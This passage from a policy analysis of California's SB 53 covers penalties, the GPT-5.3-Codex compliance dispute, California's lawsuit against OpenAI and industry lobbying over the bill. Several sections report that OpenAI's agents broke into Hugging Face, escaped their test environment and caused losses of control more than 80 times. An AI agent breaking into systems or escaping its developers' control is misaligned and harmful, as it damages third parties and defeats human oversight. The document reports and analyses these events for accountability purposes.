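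It is more useful to compare the fine with what a company might gain by breaking the law. Suppose C expects a new model to raise its revenue by 5%, or $100 million a year. Each week of delay then costs it about $1.9 million. If its framework requires another week of safety testing, C would save money by skipping the tests and paying the maximum fine, even if it were certain to get caught. The same would have been true of a first violation under the July text. For a second violation, the July text's $10 million maximum would have roughly equaled the cost of five weeks of delay, which might have been enough to change C's mind.

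SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 for a model that did harm, because it tied them to the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that cost was $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offense and $60 million for a repeat offense. The committee's staff called SB 53's final penalties "much more lenient."

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute defended even a low fine, telling the Public Press that technology companies are "very transactional" and would have "absolutely no reason to comply" without a financial penalty. Her claim may be too strong, since some companies had published safety plans before any law required them. But a fine makes a voluntary promise enforceable. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting the bill that without such a law, companies might weaken their safety and disclosure programs to compete.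 A legal duty makes weakening them harder to justify inside a company, even if the fine is low.

A ruling that C had released a dangerous model in breach of its own framework could also hurt C more than the fine would. Business customers might leave, governments might hesitate to buy from it, and people who had been harmed could cite the ruling in their own lawsuits. Even before a ruling, the Attorney General could demand internal documents that C would prefer to keep private.

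These consequences would worry most companies more than a $1 million penalty, but they depend on the state discovering the violation and suing. A company can also settle without admitting fault, which would leave customers and victims with no finding to cite. The act does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that skips a promised test on four models has broken the law once or four times. If it is four, the maximum penalty is $4 million. For a company that breaks many promises, the counting method could matter more than the maximum for each violation.

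### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under the new law came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

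OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods.

If the Midas Project was right, a company that sincerely misread its own framework would have a good argument that it broke the law unknowingly. The maximum penalty under the July version would then have been $10,000, or $100,000 if the release was dangerous. Under the final version, it is $1 million. The dispute also shows how hard it can be to prove a violation when a company writes the rule and then explains what it meant. Auditors would have checked for this kind of ambiguity under the deleted audit requirement.

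### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025), the law firm Jenner & Block told its clients that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," and that they should expect more enforcement. Bonta's most significant action against a frontier developer came a year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

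California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. His office said in a press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. The release named two new laws on chatbots and toys that the office was ready to enforce, but did not mention SB 53. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

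On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its precautions, and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

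OpenAI disputes the state's account. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

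The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on a violation of another statute. The allegation about internal policies also resembles one of SB 53's grounds for a fine, although a company's internal policies may go well beyond its published framework.

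Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, but SB 53's penalty section allows only the fine. A state official had also said in August that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would make it awkward for the state to seek a penalty for failing to report it.

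The July text might have given Bonta a stronger case under SB 53. Its broader list of reportable incidents might have covered some of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted. The reports would have gone to his office, so he might have learned of the incidents without a subpoena. If OpenAI had failed to report them, he could have sought a separate penalty for each one.

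## Which of its requests did industry win?

Industry groups won most of their written requests on disclosures and the definition of catastrophic risk. They did not get looser rules on redactions, a period to correct violations without a fine, or a law based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The most important cut, the removal of the independent audit requirement, does not match any request in the published letters.

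### Who asked for what

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent their first letter on 12 July 2025, four days after Wiener added the safety plans and reports to the bill. The Chamber of Progress criticized the same version in a separate letter. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed both letters in July. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August. In September the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote again, this time about the final text.

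These groups made conflicting requests. In its July letter, the California Chamber mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned lawmakers against giving some companies an advantage. OpenAI wanted the state to exempt smaller developers, while the trade groups objected to exempting them.

The Chamber of Progress's letter is the least reliable guide to the bill because the group objected to an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold," which SB 53 never had. SB 1047 had included one, and the group may have confused the two bills. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses still reprinted the complaint for senators on the night of the Assembly's final vote.

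In the table, "trade groups" means the California Chamber and its co-signers in either month.

| Request | Made by | Outcome | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not let the Attorney General decide whom the law covers | Trade groups | Granted | A state department advises and the Legislature decides |
| Define a frontier model | Trade groups | Granted | A foundation model above 10^26 operations |
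| Do not add up harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" | Trade groups | Granted | Only a single incident counts |
| Exclude public information, federal operations and non-material contributions | Trade groups | Granted | All three excluded |
| Let companies describe safety plans in general terms | Trade groups | Granted | No requirement of "specific detail" |
| Accept model cards with short summaries | Trade groups | Granted | Cards and summaries suffice |
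| Do not define contractors as employees | Trade groups | Granted | Contractors have no protection |
| Merge overlapping definitions | Trade groups | Mostly granted | "Dangerous capability" is gone |
| Exclude cyber threats | Trade groups | Partly granted | Only unsupervised cyberattacks count |
| Ban false statements only if intentional or reckless | Trade groups | Partly granted | Exemption for reasonable statements in good faith |
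| Allow time to investigate an incident | Trade groups | Partly granted | Still 15 days, but developers may amend a report |
| Do not hold developers responsible for other companies' modifications | Trade groups | Partly granted | Clearer rule on compute, but no general exemption |
| Treat federal or European commitments as compliance | OpenAI | Partly granted | Federal standards only, for incident reporting only |
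| Exempt smaller developers | OpenAI | Partly granted | No framework or fines, but some duties |
| Exclude blackmail and theft by deception | Trade groups | Refused | Extortion and theft by false pretense count |
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not on size | Trade groups, Chamber of Progress | Refused | Compute and revenue decide |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct a violation | Trade groups | Refused | No such period |
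| Enforce the law only against material failures | Trade groups | Refused | Fines depend on severity, with no such limit |
| Do not make companies justify redactions | Trade groups, Chamber of Progress | Refused | They still must |
| Leave whistleblowing to existing law | Trade groups | Refused | A separate chapter remains |

### The closest matches

The final rules on transparency reports are very close to what the trade groups requested in their July letter. The groups wanted developers to be able to rely on existing model cards and give only a high-level summary of their evaluations and of any third-party involvement. The final text allows all of this. In September the groups wrote that they appreciated the changes to the reports and to the level of detail in safety plans. They had also asked lawmakers to remove the transparency report entirely, but lawmakers kept it and added seven basic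 facts that it must contain.

The groups had given two reasons for wanting less detail in safety plans. One was flexibility, so that a company would not have to keep using a safeguard after finding a better one. But the July text already let a company change its plan at any time if it published and justified the change.

Their second reason was security. They compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. This is a fair worry, but the July text let companies redact material to protect their cybersecurity. Lawmakers loosened the whole list, though they could have relaxed only the cybersecurity item.

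Three of the exclusions from catastrophic risk may also have come from the July letter, though staff did not explain their origin. In the letter, the trade groups gave six examples of what a safety plan should leave out, including publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation," which is probably a slip for federal operations. The final text excludes all three. None of the published letters includes the rule that losses in the value of equity do not count.

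The groups had less success getting the definitions simplified. In July they complained that three terms overlapped: catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability. Lawmakers removed "dangerous capability" but gave the whistleblower chapter its own versions of the other two, so the act has four definitions, one more than the July text.

### Who answers for a modified model?

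The trade groups did not want a model's original developer to be responsible for changes that other companies made to it. The final text helps them slightly, because it counts only later modifications that "the developer applies" toward the compute threshold. If another company fine-tunes a model just below the threshold, that fine-tuning should not make the original developer a frontier developer.

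In September the groups asked lawmakers to go further and state that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, contains no such statement.

Suppose Company C, the large developer in the earlier examples, publishes a frontier model's weights. An unrelated startup removes the safeguards from its copy, and someone uses expert help from that copy to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. Under the act, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify. If C could have foreseen that someone would remove the safeguards, its framework should probably have covered the risk.

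C might also have to report the deaths. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models," and it is unclear whether the startup's version still counts as C's model. The trade groups called such reporting infeasible for a developer that does not control the system. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when C discovers the incident, so C does not have to report deaths it doesn't know about.

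The exclusion for non-material contributions would help C only if its model had played a minor part in the harm. Another change went against the groups. The final text no longer limits the safety plan's incident section to models the developer controls.

There is a good reason not to exempt C altogether. It cannot recall the weights once it has published them, so the best time to consider how people might modify the model is before release, and C is best placed to do this. However, it cannot predict every modification, and the act gives little guidance on how far ahead C must look.

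### How far did lawmakers meet OpenAI's request?

OpenAI's request came from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August. The letter does not mention SB 53 by name. It asks California to consider frontier developers compliant with state requirements if they take either of two steps:

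- sign a parallel framework such as the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can adopt under the AI Act
- make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for national security risks

OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI. Read literally, the letter's proposal would therefore have let OpenAI satisfy California without doing anything more. A company could also have complied by signing a framework or making an agreement, even if it didn't keep the promises in it. OpenAI may have been willing to accept a stricter version, but it did not propose one.

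The company had a reasonable point about duplication. Lehane argued that national bodies can run tests that need sensitive information and security expertise, which a state lacks. But SB 53 mainly required companies to publish information, and did not require California to test models. The European code would not have fully replaced that requirement because, according to Transformer, it requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full.

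Lawmakers granted only a small part of the request. California can accept a federal standard only for incident reporting, and the developer must meet that standard. Signing the European code does not exempt a developer from any of SB 53's duties. A developer can still use one document for both the code and SB 53 if the document meets California's requirements and the developer publishes it.

Another clause might help a company with a federal agreement. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal entity. If a CAISI agreement counted as a contract and required test results to stay secret, the company could argue that it did not have to summarize those results in public. But the July text already had this clause, with "large developer" in place of "frontier developer," so it was not a response to OpenAI's letter.

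When it published the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making AI safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and Transformer reported that he suspected the company simply wanted fewer bills. Newsom saw more value in state action and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, described the law in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states.

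### The bar on local rules

The final text stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The July text had no such clause. The ban covers any such rule "adopted" on or after 1 January 2025, so it could cancel one that a city passed months before SB 53 became law.

San Francisco, for example, could not require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement that lawmakers had removed from SB 53. It could still limit how its own police use chatbots or how much noise a data center makes, because those rules are not specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

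The bar on local rules may be narrower than it appears. If "catastrophic risk" has the same meaning here as in the rest of the act, it does not include cyberattacks that a person directs. A city could then argue that SB 53 does not stop it from adopting a rule about frontier developers and those attacks, although other limits on local power might.

No one asked for this clause in the published letters. Transformer reported that companies were complaining, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, about a patchwork of state laws. The clause would prevent a similar patchwork of city laws, but it cannot stop other states from passing their own. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the clause among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, so someone may have requested it privately. The bill's supporters probably gave up little by accepting it,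 because few cities have the staff to oversee frontier AI.

### Reactions to the final text

The concessions did not shorten the list of opponents. In July, committee staff recorded two organizations that opposed the bill outright and four that opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. In September, the same four wanted further amendments, and five organizations opposed the bill outright. The three new opponents were the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. They may have been reacting to the duties Wiener added in July, not to the final text.

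After the bill passed, MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) still described the California Chamber and TechNet as having lobbied against it. The two groups' September letter is polite but repeats several of the July complaints. It also claims that the bill covers powerful models only if their developers have at least $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers also have duties under the bill.

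The groups' objection to the whistleblower chapter was partly inconsistent. They criticized the phrase "specific and substantial danger" as too subjective, but they also said federal laws adequately protect employees who report "substantial and specific dangers," which is nearly the same standard.

Every organization that supported the bill in July was still on the committee's list of supporters in September, and Anthropic had joined them. Anthropic wrote in its letter that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on any. It welcomed SB 53's focus on disclosure after what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also pointed out that it already followed many of the practices the bill required, so it had less to lose by supporting the bill than a developer with no safety plan might have had.

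Anthropic wrote that SB 53 put the Working Group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. This overstates how much verification the final text allows. Outsiders can verify some disclosures, but lawmakers had removed the audits that the committee added for that purpose.

The bill's sponsors emphasized the parts that had survived. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) lists published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Its California director, Teri Olle, said the state could now "hold AI developers accountable to the public interest." All four survived, but the September amendments changed every one except CalCompute.

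Encode (2025), another sponsor, published a letter to Newsom from groups that had campaigned against the harms of social media. The groups argued that policymakers had failed to act early on social media and should not repeat that mistake with AI. For people who held this view, a weaker law in 2025 could be better than a stronger bill that Newsom vetoed.

Other observers were less enthusiastic. The AI Safety Newsletter called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had criticized SB 1047, told Transformer shortly before the floor amendments that disclosures about biological risk would do little to make ordinary Americans trust AI companies. He still thought the bill might be worth passing.

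OpenAI's public position changed a year later. In August 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company was asking California for more regulation. In September, it endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditing (Nair, 2026). Nair describes SB 813 as mandating independent risk assessments, but the version that the Assembly privacy committee considered in July 2026 left audits voluntary. OpenAI took these positions after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they are poor evidence of what it wanted in 2025.

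### Did the requests cause the changes?

A match between a request and a change is weak evidence by itself that the request led to the change, because the trade groups asked for so many things that almost any rewrite would have included some of them. The evidence is stronger when the match is detailed and nobody else had an obvious reason to want the change.

The changes to transparency reports meet both conditions. Several parts of the July request appear together in the final text, and the Working Group had wanted more disclosure. Industry pressure is therefore the most likely explanation, although a company such as Anthropic could have suggested the same wording.

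The exclusion for public information is harder to trace. The trade groups asked for it but supported their case by quoting the Working Group's advice to focus on marginal risk, so lawmakers could have followed either source.

The Attorney General's loss of power also has more than one possible explanation. The July letter argued that the office lacked expertise and that elected legislators should make major policy decisions. It mentioned yearly reviews by a legislative committee as one alternative, and the final text requires yearly reviews by the Department of Technology. But that department answers to the governor, so his staff could also have wanted the change.

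MultiState attributes another change to Newsom's veto message, which had raised concerns about risks from small developers. In its account, Wiener responded by requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers. The trade groups had raised the same concern but wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk. A report that lists seven basic facts does little to satisfy either Newsom or the trade groups.

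The higher revenue threshold can't simply be credited to industry influence, because the trade groups opposed thresholds based on company size. Their September letter quoted the Working Group's view that these "seem to be generally undesirable." The Working Group feared that such thresholds would miss small companies with risky models and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids catching those large companies because a company must also meet the compute threshold, but it can still miss the small ones.

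OpenAI asked for exemptions for smaller developers in a letter sent 18 days before the Appropriations Committee raised the revenue threshold. But the July text already exempted companies with up to $100 million in revenue, and OpenAI did not suggest a new figure in the letter. OpenAI was also large enough to face the heaviest duties under either threshold, so the increase did not exempt it.

Some of the amendments went against industry. Lawmakers refused the 60-day correction period and removed the 30 days that the July text had allowed for correcting a first minor violation. They also raised the maximum fine for most violations. These changes suggest that the trade groups did not control the drafting.

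The audit requirement is the hardest case to judge. In the only published letter written while the audit clause was in the bill, OpenAI did not mention audits. Its proposal would have made them unnecessary for any company that California treated as compliant, but lawmakers did not adopt it. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff still described "auditing requirements" in their analysis for 20 August, nine days before the committee amended the bill.

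Private objections from industry are the most likely reason for the deletion of the audits. Trade groups had resisted other auditing bills, and staff said that lawmakers narrowed this one to address opponents' concerns. Other explanations are weak. The Working Group had supported outside evaluation, and Newsom's veto message had called for consequences that were "clear and enforceable," which audits would have helped to achieve. The audits were the committee's idea, and at the July hearing, according to CalMatters, Wiener said he accepted the committee's amendments "as outlined in the analysis." He may have found the audits easier to give up for that reason, but this doesn't explain who wanted them deleted.
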